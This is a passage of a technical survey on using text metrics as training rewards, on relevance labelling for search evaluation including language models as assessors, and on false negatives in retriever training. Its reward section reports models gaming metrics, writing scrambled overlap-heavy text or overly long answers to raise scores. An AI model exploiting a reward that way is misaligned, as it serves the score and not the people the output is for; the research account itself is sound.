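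COMET also uses the source text, so it can recognise a faithful translation that differs from the reference. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes a multilingual network that embeds the tokens of the source, candidate and reference, a pooling layer that turns each text into a single vector, and another network that predicts a score from the three vectors. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained separate versions on direct human ratings, the amount of editing a translation needed, and scores from a detailed error-grading scheme.

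### Turning a metric into a reward

None of these metrics gives a gradient for the model that wrote the text. BLEU counts matches, which change only when words change. BERTScore and BLEURT use differentiable networks, but they score words the model has already sampled, and a small change in the model's probabilities does not change those words.

Reinforcement learning needs only the score, not its gradient. Minimum risk training, a related method from translation, samples a set $S$ of candidates and raises their expected score:

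$$\sum_{y\in S} q(y)\,\text{BLEU}(y,y^*), \qquad q(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\sum_{y'\in S}\pi_\theta(y')}$$

Here $y^*$ is the reference and $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the model's probability for candidate $y$. Suppose three candidates have shares $q$ of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and BLEU scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. The expected score is 0.36. Training lowers the probability of the first candidate, which scores below this average, and raises that of the other two, especially the second.

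From 2016 to 2018, researchers applied such methods to translation, image captioning and summarisation. This let them train systems on the metric they used for evaluation, and training on the model's own outputs reduced exposure bias. Metric scores rose, but according to Gehrmann's history of the field, models learned to write less fluent text that maximised overlap. This can happen because even a scrambled sentence such as "cars foreign like people" can get a perfect ROUGE-1 score. Training was also unstable.

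The common remedy was to mix the metric with cross-entropy:

$$L = \lambda\,L_{\text{metric}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{cross-entropy}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance. The cross-entropy term discourages the model from shifting entirely to scrambled text, but it can stay low even when most of the model's samples are bad. Some researchers added hand-written rewards for other qualities. Gehrmann reports that metrics based on meaning later reduced the problem considerably, because relevant words no longer scored as well without a fluent context.

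Recent work often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences within a group count as much as large ones, so a metric that barely separates good responses from bad can produce a training signal that is mostly noise.

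The choice of metric affects what a model learns. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) reports training a speech model to answer spoken questions with BLEU, METEOR or one of three versions of ROUGE as the reward. Each reward produced the best result on its own metric, usually with worse results on the others. Using BLEU as the reward gave the highest average.

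### References for long answers

Long answers can differ from a reference in more ways than translations can. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reference but replaces the overlap formula with PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter scorer that takes the reference and the answer together as input and predicts a quality rating between 0 and 1. PrefBERT was trained on about 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5, using the squared error of the predicted rating as the loss. The design is nearly the same as BLEURT's, but applied to longer texts and used as a reward.

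Li and colleagues used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter chat model on questions from Reddit, general instructions and writing tasks. They compared four rewards, including a general reward model that scores answers without a reference. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5, and four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names.

| Reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
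|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 rated the models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore below the starting model. GPT-4 rated the policy trained with the general reward model as highly as the one trained with PrefBERT, but human raters ranked it last because it had learned to write very long answers.

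PrefBERT's lead among human raters is less certain. Its overall rating of 3.36 can't be an average of its reported ratings on the three datasets, which are all higher (3.50 to 3.60). The share of answers rated 4 or higher rises more clearly, from 38% for the starting model to 51%, but this overall figure has the same inconsistency.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that plain BLEU can work much better than these results suggest. The paper tested BLEU on 889 pairs of chatbot responses that users had compared. With five references written by language models, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, close to the 76.7% of a reward model with eight billion parameters. Always choosing the longer response achieved 65.1%. BLEU needed good references, though, and its agreement fell to 60.9% with one reference from a very weak model.

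They then used BLEU as the reward for a seven-billion-parameter model, training it on 5,000 prompts where its original responses had low BLEU scores. Its average on four chat benchmarks, all graded by a language model, rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 for training with the reward model. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of responses and judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. The two models scored almost the same on a set of creative tasks.

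The quality of the references probably explains part of the difference between the two papers. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model directly on its references, its GPT-4 rating fell from 3.59 to 2.59, which they blame partly on casual or inaccurate answers from Reddit. Fine-tuning on Chang and colleagues' references raised their model's score from 34.3 to 40.0. Their starting model also had no chat training, so it had more to learn from the references. A reward that measures closeness to a reference can lower the quality of a model's answers to that of the reference. PrefBERT used the same references as ROUGE-L, so its advantage presumably came from its training on ratings.

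### Scoring a text by the questions it answers

For a report of several pages, a good reference may not exist at all. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reward to Targeted Reward*, replaced it with a list of facts that a thorough answer should contain. Their method, ProxyReward, works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes broad questions that need long answers, 9,271 in total across 40 subjects.
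2. For each broad question, it also writes about 15 true-or-false questions and their answers.
3. The model in training writes several long responses to the broad question.
4. GPT-4o-mini reads each response and answers the true-or-false questions from it. The reward is the share of answers that match the recorded ones.
5. The responses with the highest and lowest rewards form a pair, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

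This resembles grading with a rubric, except that every item tests for a specific piece of information. Guo and colleagues evaluated the method on ProxyQA, a benchmark with the same structure but human-written questions. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 25.0% to 30.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 32.4% to 35.1%, slightly above GPT-4-Turbo at 33.9%. When the reward was instead a language model's general assessment of quality, the scores fell to 23.4% and 25.7%.

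Because the benchmark and the reward use the same kind of test, these gains show better coverage of expected facts rather than better writing overall. The correct answer to most of the training questions is "true", so the reward penalises omissions but rarely catches a false claim that no question covers. Nobody checked the answer key by hand, and an error in it would reward a false statement. The comparison with human judgement covered only 10 pairs of responses. ProxyReward agreed with the majority of three experts on 8 of them, and random guessing would do at least as well about 5% of the time.

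### Metrics and reward models

PrefBERT's similarity to BLEURT fits Gehrmann's argument that metrics and reward models do much the same job. Yet he found that fewer than 10% of the two fields' citations were to each other. The count relied on keywords, so it is approximate.

Gehrmann supports the argument with two small tests. In the first, a scorer has to pick which of two translations of similar quality people rated higher. He added CometKiwi to published results for much larger language models acting as judges. CometKiwi is a 2022 relative of COMET that needs no reference and has 550 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

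| Scorer | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

Gehrmann concludes that CometKiwi, the small metric, outperforms the judges on text in languages other than English. It does on average over German and Chinese, but it beats both judges only on Chinese. On translations into English it is the weakest of the three, and GPT-4o leads it by 12 and 18 points.

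The second test used 7,793 news summaries from the SEAHORSE dataset, in which people had judged whether the source article supported each summary. A model trained on SEAHORSE judgements reached a correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for general language models acting as judges with the same instructions as the human raters. The two reasoning models among these judges agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. Gehrmann suggests that the judges rely on similar features of the text. He also notes that quirks in the annotations may have favoured the model trained on SEAHORSE, because it had learned from the same kind of data.

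Both tests compare a specialist with generalists on the specialist's own task, and the generalists are prompted language models rather than reward models trained on human preferences. The tests give developers good reason to try an existing metric before building a reward for translation or factual summaries. They are weaker evidence on whether metrics and reward models are interchangeable, and Gehrmann's account suggests that they often are not. A metric usually measures one quality under a standard definition, so that different organisations can compare results. A reward model for a chatbot has to score many kinds of task and also, unlike CometKiwi, whether the chatbot refuses requests that its developer's policy forbids.

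His case is stronger for methods than for models. Metric researchers routinely check whether a scorer ranks individual outputs correctly and whether the size of its scores is meaningful, while reward model benchmarks mostly test whether the best output is ranked first. GRPO depends on the relative size of the rewards within each group, so a reward model can do well on such a benchmark and still give a poor training signal.

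## Deciding which passages are relevant

Developers train and score search systems using relevance labels, which record someone's decisions about which passages are relevant to each query. They don't need to compare a system's output with a reference text, because the system selects passages that already exist.

### Senses of relevance

In a review of thirty years of research, Saracevic (2007) describes relevance as a relation between information and a context, which includes the searcher's topic, task, intentions and state of knowledge. The relation depends on some property, such as whether the information is on topic, is useful or matches what the searcher can take in, and it is usually a matter of degree. Two people can therefore agree about what a passage contains and still disagree about its relevance.

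He contrasts relevance with aboutness, the idea behind library catalogues. A cataloguer can decide what a book is about without knowing who will borrow it. Being on topic is the sense of relevance closest to aboutness, so it is the easiest for a stranger to judge from the query alone.

For example, a widely used set of test queries from the search engine Bing includes "is cdg airport in main paris", where CDG is Charles de Gaulle airport. Suppose a search returns this anonymous forum post: "We paid 56 euros for a taxi from CDG to our hotel near the Louvre."

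| Sense of relevance | Passes for | Fails for |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic | Anyone asking about the airport and Paris | – |
| Meets the need | A traveller wondering whether to walk to the hotel | A traveller who needs the exact location |
| New | A first-time visitor | Someone who took the same taxi last week |
| Trustworthy | Someone who wants a rough idea | Someone who has to budget for today's fare |

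A passage's relevance can also change during a search. *Relevance reconsidered* (Saracevic, 1996) points out that people revise their judgements as their intentions and knowledge change. A second post about the same taxi ride would still be on topic but would add little for someone who had just read the first.

### Cranfield and pooling

Disagreement about relevance ended the first recorded attempt to compare search systems. As Saracevic (2008) recounts in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, two rival groups in the 1950s indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for the same 98 requests and judged the results separately. Even after each group had reconsidered the other's choices, their agreement was only 30.9%. Later researchers avoided the problem by relying on a single judgement for each query and document.

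The model for later tests came from Cranfield, a British college of aeronautics, where Cyril Cleverdon led experiments in the 1950s and 1960s. A Cranfield-style test collection consists of a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of queries, and judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. Researchers can then score any system on precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system returned. If a query has 20 relevant documents and a system returns 10 documents, 8 of them relevant, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%.

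In the earliest Cranfield tests, specialists wrote each question from one document in the collection, and a search succeeded if it found that document. For the next series, researchers supplied the questions behind their own papers and judged a list of references for relevance. In both cases the judgements stayed fixed afterwards. Saracevic's 1996 paper criticises this approach because it takes only the query from the searcher. Leaving out everything else about the searcher also makes the tests repeatable, since a system's score doesn't depend on who is searching or what they already know.

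Since 1992 the US standards institute NIST has run the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which compares systems on much larger collections. Nobody could judge every document for every query, so TREC uses pooling:

1. Each participating team submits a ranked list of results for every query.
2. The organisers take the top results from each list, down to a fixed depth, and merge them into a pool without duplicates.
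3. An assessor judges every document in the pool.
4. Everything outside the pool counts as irrelevant, although nobody has read it.

Systems in TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track searched 8.8 million passages. For each query, the organisers pooled the top ten passages from each of 75 systems and added about 100 more with a separate tool. Assessors therefore judged at most about 850 passages per query, or about one in 10,000.

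Pooling gives fair comparisons if the participating systems together find most of the relevant documents. Slides from TREC cite a 1998 study by Zobel, which concluded that the early collections were incomplete but still fair to systems that had not contributed to the pool. The usual check is to remove the relevant documents that only one team found and rescore that team's system as though it had never taken part. If the score barely changes, a new system should also get a fair score.

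Pooling is less reliable for large collections. A presentation at CLEF, a European evaluation conference, explains that the top of each ranking fills with documents that contain the query's words. In a small collection, a pool of fixed depth extends past these to relevant documents with different wording, but in a large one it may not. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST now discourages researchers from using the 2021 Deep Learning collection for this reason.

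### How much assessors disagree

Researchers often measure agreement between assessors by overlap, which is the number of documents that all of them marked relevant divided by the number that at least one marked relevant. If two assessors each mark ten documents relevant and have five in common, each has accepted half of the other's choices, but the overlap is 5/15, or 33%.

Ellen Voorhees of NIST published the best-known studies in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). In one, two additional assessors rejudged up to 400 documents for each of 49 TREC queries, and the overlap between all three assessors was 30%. In the other, assessors at the University of Waterloo judged more than 13,000 documents for 50 queries, and their overlap with the original assessors was 33%. These figures come from Saracevic's 2008 review. Parry and colleagues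 give slightly higher figures for the same studies, between 36% and about 40%.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. Saracevic describes a 1964 experiment in which 46 technical professionals judged which reports were relevant to their interests, then judged them again a month later. When they read the full documents both times, the two sets of judgements agreed only 54% of the time.

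Assessors agree much more about which documents are irrelevant than about which are relevant. In a 2002 study in the same review, new assessors rejected 25% of the documents that TREC had labelled relevant and considered another 36% only marginally relevant. They accepted 1% of those that TREC had labelled irrelevant.

Although the assessors disagreed, Voorhees found that the order of the systems hardly changed when she scored them with different assessors' judgements. She scored 33 systems in one study and 74 in the other. Parry and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.89 between the resulting rankings, which means that about 19 of every 20 pairs of systems stayed in the same order.

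Parry and colleagues repeated the exercise on the 2019 Deep Learning track, whose queries lack the written descriptions of the searcher's need that older collections supplied. Eight retrieval researchers rejudged the passages, with two researchers per query. The original and new annotators all agreed on whether a passage was relevant in 45% to 48% of cases, and on its grade on a four-point scale in only 11% to 19%. The system rankings under the original and new judgments had a tau of 0.897.

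The airport query was among those with the least agreement. Both annotators wanted distances or travel times, but they defined partial relevance differently. One accepted passages about travel costs, while the other required some mention of where the airport is relative to Paris. The taxi post would therefore be partly relevant to the first annotator and irrelevant to the second, without either having made a mistake.

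### What stable rankings show

System rankings can stay the same despite this much disagreement because differences between assessors often affect all systems alike. Suppose system A returns six relevant passages in its top ten and system B returns four. If a stricter assessor rejects half of each, A still leads, three to two. Averaging over dozens of queries also reduces the effect of queries where an assessor's judgments happen to favour B.

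This supports the main use of test collections, which Voorhees describes in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* as comparing the relative effectiveness of retrieval methods. According to NIST slides, an absolute score means little because it changes with the assessor. In the example, A's precision falls from 60% to 30% even though its results are the same.

But stability does not show that any particular label is right. The two assessors in the example agree that A is better, yet the stricter one rejects half the passages that the other accepts. A developer who trains a system on those passages would teach it one assessor's opinion of each.

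Rankings can also be stable when all assessors make the same mistake. If they all ignore trustworthiness, their rankings may agree perfectly while favouring a system that returns unreliable pages. The information scientist Stephen Harter raised a related objection in 1996. He dismissed most of the evidence for stable rankings because the experiments left out the variables that matter to real users.

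The evidence has other limits. Saracevic found only seven experiments on the question in half a century. In one of them, four sets of judgements gave similar averages over 100 queries but often different results for individual queries. In another, by Voorhees, the ranking of systems changed when only highly relevant pages counted.

When a collection is heavily reused, developers may also fit their systems to the original assessors' opinions. To compare systems with people, Parry and colleagues sorted the passages by new annotators' average grades and scored that order against the original labels. They used nDCG@10, which rewards placing the highest-graded passages near the top of the first ten results and gives 1 for the best possible order. The annotators' order scored 0.81, and the best systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. Parry and colleagues suggest that a system scoring above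 0.81 may have learned the original assessors' habits rather than become better at search.

### MS MARCO and its single positives

Training a neural search system takes far more queries than TREC assessors could judge. MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset, provides more than 500,000 training queries from Bing, along with the 8.8 million passages that the 2019 track also used. It reaches this scale by recording very little about each query. According to *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021), Bing retrieved documents for a query, software extracted ten candidate passages, and an assessor looked at all ten and selected one that contained an answer. Nobody asked the assessors to mark every such passage or to choose the best one.

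Of the 6,980 queries in the development set, which researchers use to test their systems, 94% have one labelled passage and none has more than four. The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A system gets 1 for a query if it ranks the labelled passage first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the MRR is the average over all queries. If a system ranks two unlabelled passages with better answers above the labelled one, it gets 1/3, the same as if both were useless.

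Arabzadeh and colleagues compared the labelled passage for each query with the top passage from a neural system that ranked 30th on the public leaderboard. The two differed for 5,112 queries. For these, crowdworkers saw both passages side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better answered the question. They preferred the system's passage in 58.6% of cases.

For the query "what are the steps to a waltz dance", the preferred passage is unlabelled and describes the basic box step. The labelled passage refers to a missing diagram and covers mainly the leader's steps. For "what is ladder move", the labelled passage is about career ladders, while the preferred one explains an instruction in industrial programming. This second query is ambiguous, and the label reflects only one reading of it.

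Because crowdworkers make mistakes, the researchers also checked their judgments on cases where the system's top passage was the labelled one. Workers compared it with the system's second choice and preferred the labelled passage 65.7% of the time. This suggests that their choices were informative, but it also shows considerable noise, so 58.6% is a rough estimate.

In a second experiment, the researchers collected the top passages of 12 leading systems for 500 queries, added the originally labelled passage, and had workers compare every pair. The passage that won most often became the new label. A system that was perfect under the old labels would have an MRR of only 0.33 under the new ones, while the best real system scored 0.58. The new labels favour real systems to some extent, because nearly all the candidates were passages that one of those systems had ranked first. But in direct comparisons,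 the top passages of three systems beat the originally labelled ones by a statistically significant margin.

The order of systems changed more than in the TREC studies. Tau between the old and new rankings of 16 systems was 0.65, so about one pair of systems in six swapped places, including several at the top of the leaderboard. Disagreement between assessors matters more when each query has a single label. Replacing an arbitrary answer with the best available one also changes what the score measures.

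Defenders of MS MARCO reasonably reply that improvements on its leaderboard also appear under TREC's more thorough labels. Arabzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the leaderboard's top system ranked lower under TREC's labels. They propose keeping one label per query, but making it the best known answer and updating it whenever a system finds a better one.

Sparse labels cause a separate problem in training, where an unlabelled relevant passage becomes a false negative. RocketQA, which described a leading system at the time, examined unlabelled passages that the system had ranked highly and judged about 70% of them relevant.

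### The case for language models as assessors

Language models could fill many of these gaps because they label passages far faster than people can. Developers could have a model judge every passage a new system returns, instead of assuming that passages people haven't judged are irrelevant.

Supporters of using language models to judge relevance point mainly to system rankings. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) had six language models label results from two TREC collections, then ranked the submitted systems by those labels. With a standard prompt, UMBRELA, the rankings from two GPT-4o models and two open models with about 70 billion parameters matched the rankings from human labels with a tau of 0.90 to 0.94. This is at least as high as the tau of about 0.89 and 0.90 between human assessors,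 although the collections and systems differ. The models read 80-token summaries rather than full documents. All six models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Earlier studies reached similar conclusions. In one, language models with prompts chosen to match real searchers' preferences identified strong systems and difficult queries about as well as human assessors did. Another found that machine labels could replace human labels for ranking systems in the TREC 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track.

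If human assessors disagree about two thirds of the documents that at least one of them marks relevant, supporters of using language models to judge relevance can fairly ask why a model should have to match one assessor.

### Overrating, wording and persona

Critics reply that a high tau can hide errors in ranking the best systems, because most pairs in a long ranking match a strong system with a weak one and are easy to order. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, cite experiments in which tau fell to about 0.51 among the 20 best systems, which means that machine and human labels ordered about one pair in four differently. Comparisons among the best systems matter most to developers who want to know whether a new system improves on the best existing one.

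The errors may also lean in one direction. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared yes-or-no labels from four small open models with TREC's. The table shows their results for the 2019 track. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Model | Wrongly relevant | Wrongly irrelevant | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 38% | 4% | 0.25 |
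| Llama-3.2-3B | 19% | 11% | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 7% | 0.37 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21% | 6% | 0.42 |

These kappas are low, but those between people on the same track were little higher. Parry and colleagues found values of 0.28 to 0.31 in groups that included the original assessor, and 0.34 to 0.47 between the new annotators alone. The comparison is only approximate because the two papers used different samples of passages, which can affect kappa. The errors differed more clearly in direction. All four models were more likely to accept a passage that TREC had rejected than to reject one it had accepted, whereas Parry and colleagues' annotators tended to lower the original grades.

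Saha and colleagues asked models to mark the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles and compared their choices with passages human assessors had highlighted. Some models accepted too many documents, but larger and newer ones accepted too few. The models had particular trouble when only a short passage in a long article was relevant.

Features unrelated to relevance also affect machine labels. When Yu and colleagues shortened passages while keeping their meaning, the models gave them lower grades. In another test, they added a sentence to irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", one added sentence mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of "word grouping", and another answered the question without using either word. They conclude that the models respond strongly to surface wording. When the models chose the better of two passages, reversing the order changed their choice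 in 24% to 45% of pairs.

Mohtadi and colleagues varied the persona assigned to the model in the prompt. One persona was instructed to favour well-supported content and penalise unsubstantiated claims, even in passages on the right topic. With this persona, tau for Llama-3.1-8B on one collection fell from 0.90 to 0.63. This drop should not simply be counted as error, because the persona was meant to judge trustworthiness, while the human labels were closer to topical relevance. But the same model's tau also fell, to 0.72, with personas chosen to have little connection to the query. For the four larger models, tau on that collection stayed between 0.87 and 0.95 with every persona.

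### When similar models rank and judge

Many search systems now use a language model to rank passages, or train on rankings that one produced. If a similar model then supplies the relevance labels, the evaluation becomes circular. For example, if both models overrate passages that repeat the query's words, the system ranks those passages first and the labels mark them as relevant, so the mistake raises the system's score. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that the passages are relevant.

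Yu and colleagues and Mohtadi and colleagues both warn about circularity, but neither paper measures how much it raises scores. Human relabelling gives some reason for concern, since Parry and colleagues found that systems based on language models, or trained to imitate them, changed rank more than others under the new labels. Systems that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly. Parry and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to GPT-4o's sensitivity to the order in which it receives passages, a fault that a judge reading one passage at a time would not share. The risk is therefore greatest when the ranker and the judge have the same weaknesses, and using a different model as judge helps only if its weaknesses differ.

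Saha and colleagues conclude that language models can greatly reduce the work of human assessors but cannot replace them. Models and people can divide the passages between them, but a model's confidence is a poor guide to which labels to accept without human review. In Yu and colleagues' yes-or-no test, all four models had an average confidence above 95% even when they were wrong. Saha and colleagues describe a method that instead uses a small set of human judgements to estimate how reliable the model's scores are, so people still have to label some passages before deciding which ones to leave to the model.

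## Training a retriever from incomplete labels

A search system loses some credit in a test when a relevant passage is unlabelled. The missing label does more harm in training, because the usual loss trains the system to rank that passage lower. The amount of harm depends on the loss and on which unlabelled passages developers use as examples of irrelevant ones.

### Dual encoders and the contrastive loss

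Neural search usually starts with a dual encoder, which embeds the query and each passage separately and scores the passage by the similarity between the two embeddings. A passage's embedding does not depend on the query, so developers can compute the passage embeddings in advance. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, timed such a search at about 12 milliseconds. A cross-encoder, which reads the query and a passage together, took 1.15 seconds to score 100 candidates. Cross-encoders are usually more accurate, so many systems find candidates with a dual encoder and reorder them with a cross-encoder.

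Each training example contains a query, a labelled passage (the positive) and several passages that training treats as irrelevant (the negatives). The contrastive loss is cross-entropy applied to the task of picking out the positive:

$$L = -\ln\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ is the score of the positive, $s_i$ is the score of negative $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The fraction is the positive's share of the exponentiated scores. The slope of the loss with respect to $s_i$ is $p_i/\tau$, where $p_i$ is the share of negative $i$. Training therefore pushes hardest on the negatives with the highest scores, and a low temperature strengthens this concentration.

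### The harm from one false negative

Suppose the temperature is 0.05 and a query has three passages, two of them relevant but only one labelled.

| Passage | Score | Share | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, labelled | 0.80 | 0.599 | −8.0 |
| Relevant, unlabelled | 0.78 | 0.401 | 8.0 |
| Irrelevant | 0.30 | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |

The loss is 0.51. Gradient descent lowers any score with a positive gradient, and it lowers the unlabelled relevant passage's score about 15,000 times as strongly as the irrelevant one's. At a temperature of 1, the two gradients would be 0.38 and 0.23, so a low temperature greatly increases the harm from this kind of error.

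Without the false negative, the loss would be 0.00005 and the model would hardly change. To bring the loss down to 0.05 with the false negative included, the model has to score one relevant passage about 0.15 higher than another. The two passages may differ only in length, wording or source, and the encoder may learn to rely on such differences for other queries.

### Why training needs hard negatives

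Choosing negatives at random would avoid most false negatives, since almost every passage in a large collection is irrelevant to a given query. It also takes little computation. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) describes reusing the positives of the other questions in a training batch, so a batch of 128 questions gives each one 127 negatives without encoding any more passages. The paper's best model added one hard negative per question, a passage that shared many of the question's words but did not contain the answer.

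The model learns very little from random negatives once it has learned the basics. The irrelevant passage in the example has a gradient of 0.0005, and a typical random passage would have an even smaller one. Suppose 100 of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages are hard to tell from the positive. About one in 11,000 random samples of eight would include one of them. Xiong and colleagues checked how many of the negatives used in training were among the 100 that the model scored highest. The overlap was zero for random negatives and 15% for negatives from BM25, a standard formula for keyword search.

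Their method, ANCE, uses the model's own mistakes instead:

1. Embed the whole collection with a recent copy of the model.
2. For each query, retrieve the 200 passages with the highest scores and set aside any labelled ones.
3. Draw one of the rest at random as the negative.
4. Train for 10,000 batches, then embed the collection again with the updated model.

These negatives produced gradients orders of magnitude larger. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on MS MARCO, counting only the top ten results. Keyword search alone scored 0.240.

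| Negatives | MRR |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.261 |
| BM25 | 0.299 |
| BM25 and random | 0.311 |
| ANCE | 0.330 |

The hardest negatives are also the most likely to be mislabelled. ANCE selects unlabelled passages that the model scores as relevant, and as the model improves, more of those passages really are relevant. *RocketQA* (2020) estimates that about 70% of such passages are relevant, based on the top results for 100 MS MARCO questions. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) adds that a model shown only near-positives may fail to learn good general representations, even if every label is correct.

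Researchers disagree about how much harm unfiltered hard negatives do. In RocketQA's experiments, these negatives made the retriever worse. *Condenser* (2021) reports clear gains from them, even for an ordinary BERT model, and suggests that its own retriever had found better negatives. ANCE also improved results without filtering. Drawing negatives from the top 200 retrieved passages probably includes fewer false negatives than drawing them from the top ten, so sampling depth may explain part of the disagreement.

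### Filtering by score

The simplest remedy is to discard negatives that look too relevant. RocketQA scored candidate negatives with a cross-encoder and kept only those predicted irrelevant with high confidence, which improved the retriever.

RocketQA reached an MRR of 0.370, compared with 0.330 for ANCE. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) attributes the whole difference to removing false negatives. This overstates the effect, because RocketQA also used far more negatives per query and additional training data.

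A rule that takes less compute compares each negative's score with the positive's. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes models for searching images of pages, keeps only negatives that score below 95% of the positive's score. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers* uses the same threshold. In the three-passage example, the cutoff would be 0.76, which removes the false negative and keeps the irrelevant passage.

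The rule depends on the labelled passage being a good answer. If an assessor picked a mediocre passage that scores 0.60, the cutoff falls to 0.57, which would remove useful hard negatives at 0.65 and keep a relevant passage at 0.55 as a negative. SimANS, a method summarised in *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), instead favours negatives that rank near the positive and are neither too hard nor too easy. Any score-based rule still treats two passages with the same score alike, even if only one answers the query.

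A cross-encoder can also supply the training target. *MD2PR* (Li, Hai and Tang, 2023) filters false negatives with a threshold that changes during training, and also trains the dual encoder to reproduce the cross-encoder's scores. If the cross-encoder gave each relevant passage in the example a share of 0.5, this part of the loss would give the unlabelled one a gradient of (0.40 − 0.50)/0.05, or about −2.0, so training would raise its score.

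This helps only when the cross-encoder is right, and cross-encoders often learn from the same incomplete labels. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well six cross-encoders could find the false negatives that GPT-4o had identified. Even the best cross-encoder had a precision of only 53% on one of the four datasets and 64% on another.

### Making the loss more tolerant

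Wang, Zhang and Nguyen (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of False Negatives in Dense Retrieval*, keep the labels and change the loss:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \ell(p^+) - \beta\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{p}\ell(p)$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is minus the logarithm of passage $p$'s share, $p^+$ is the positive, the sum covers all $K$ passages for the query, and $\beta$ is a weight. The subtracted average, called a confidence regulariser, is large when some passages have tiny shares, so it rewards the model for separating the passages more clearly.

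With this loss, the gradient on a negative becomes $[(1-\beta)p_i+\beta/K]/\tau$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the gradient on the false negative (the unlabelled relevant passage) falls from 8.0 to 7.3, while that on the irrelevant passage rises from 0.0005 to 3.3. If the query had 98 irrelevant passages instead of one, each with a score of 0.30, the gradient on the false negative would fall to 4.1. The regulariser thus shifts some of the gradient to passages with low scores, but the loss still pushes the false negative's score down.

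Wang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, minimising this loss on the noisy data is equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss on clean data. Such a $\beta$ must exist between 0 and 1 if the similarity scores are bounded and every labelled passage is relevant. The proof assumes that mislabelled pairs are less likely than correctly labelled ones. RocketQA's 70% estimate suggests that this assumption may fail for the hardest negatives.

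The regulariser produced modest gains. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, it raised the share of questions with an answer among the top 20 passages from 78.4% to 79.5%. On a set of trivia questions, the share rose from 79.3% to 79.8%. These retrievers used unbounded scores, so the researchers had to keep $\beta$ at 0.001 or less.

They also used the regularised model as a filter, keeping a hard negative only if its $\ell$ exceeds the average for the query. In the three-passage example, the values are 0.51, 0.91 and 10.5, with an average of 4.0, so the filter drops the false negative. With AR2, a stronger retriever, the filter raised the share of Natural Questions questions with an answer in the top five passages from 77.9% to 79.2%, compared with 78.6% for SimANS.

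Label smoothing, an older way to tolerate bad labels, gives each negative a small target share. With a target of 0.05 for both negatives in the example, the gradient on the false negative falls from 8.0 to 7.0. But the gradient on the irrelevant passage becomes −1.0, so training raises its score.

### Relabelling with language models

A language model can read a suspected false negative and judge whether it answers the query, regardless of the score a retriever gave it. Thakur and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check the negatives in seven training datasets, then used the more reliable GPT-4o to recheck the examples GPT-4o-mini had flagged. The share of examples with at least one false negative ranged from about 3% in a dataset of scientific papers to more than half in MS MARCO. They report 56% for MS MARCO, but their counts (326,301 of 485,823) give 67%.

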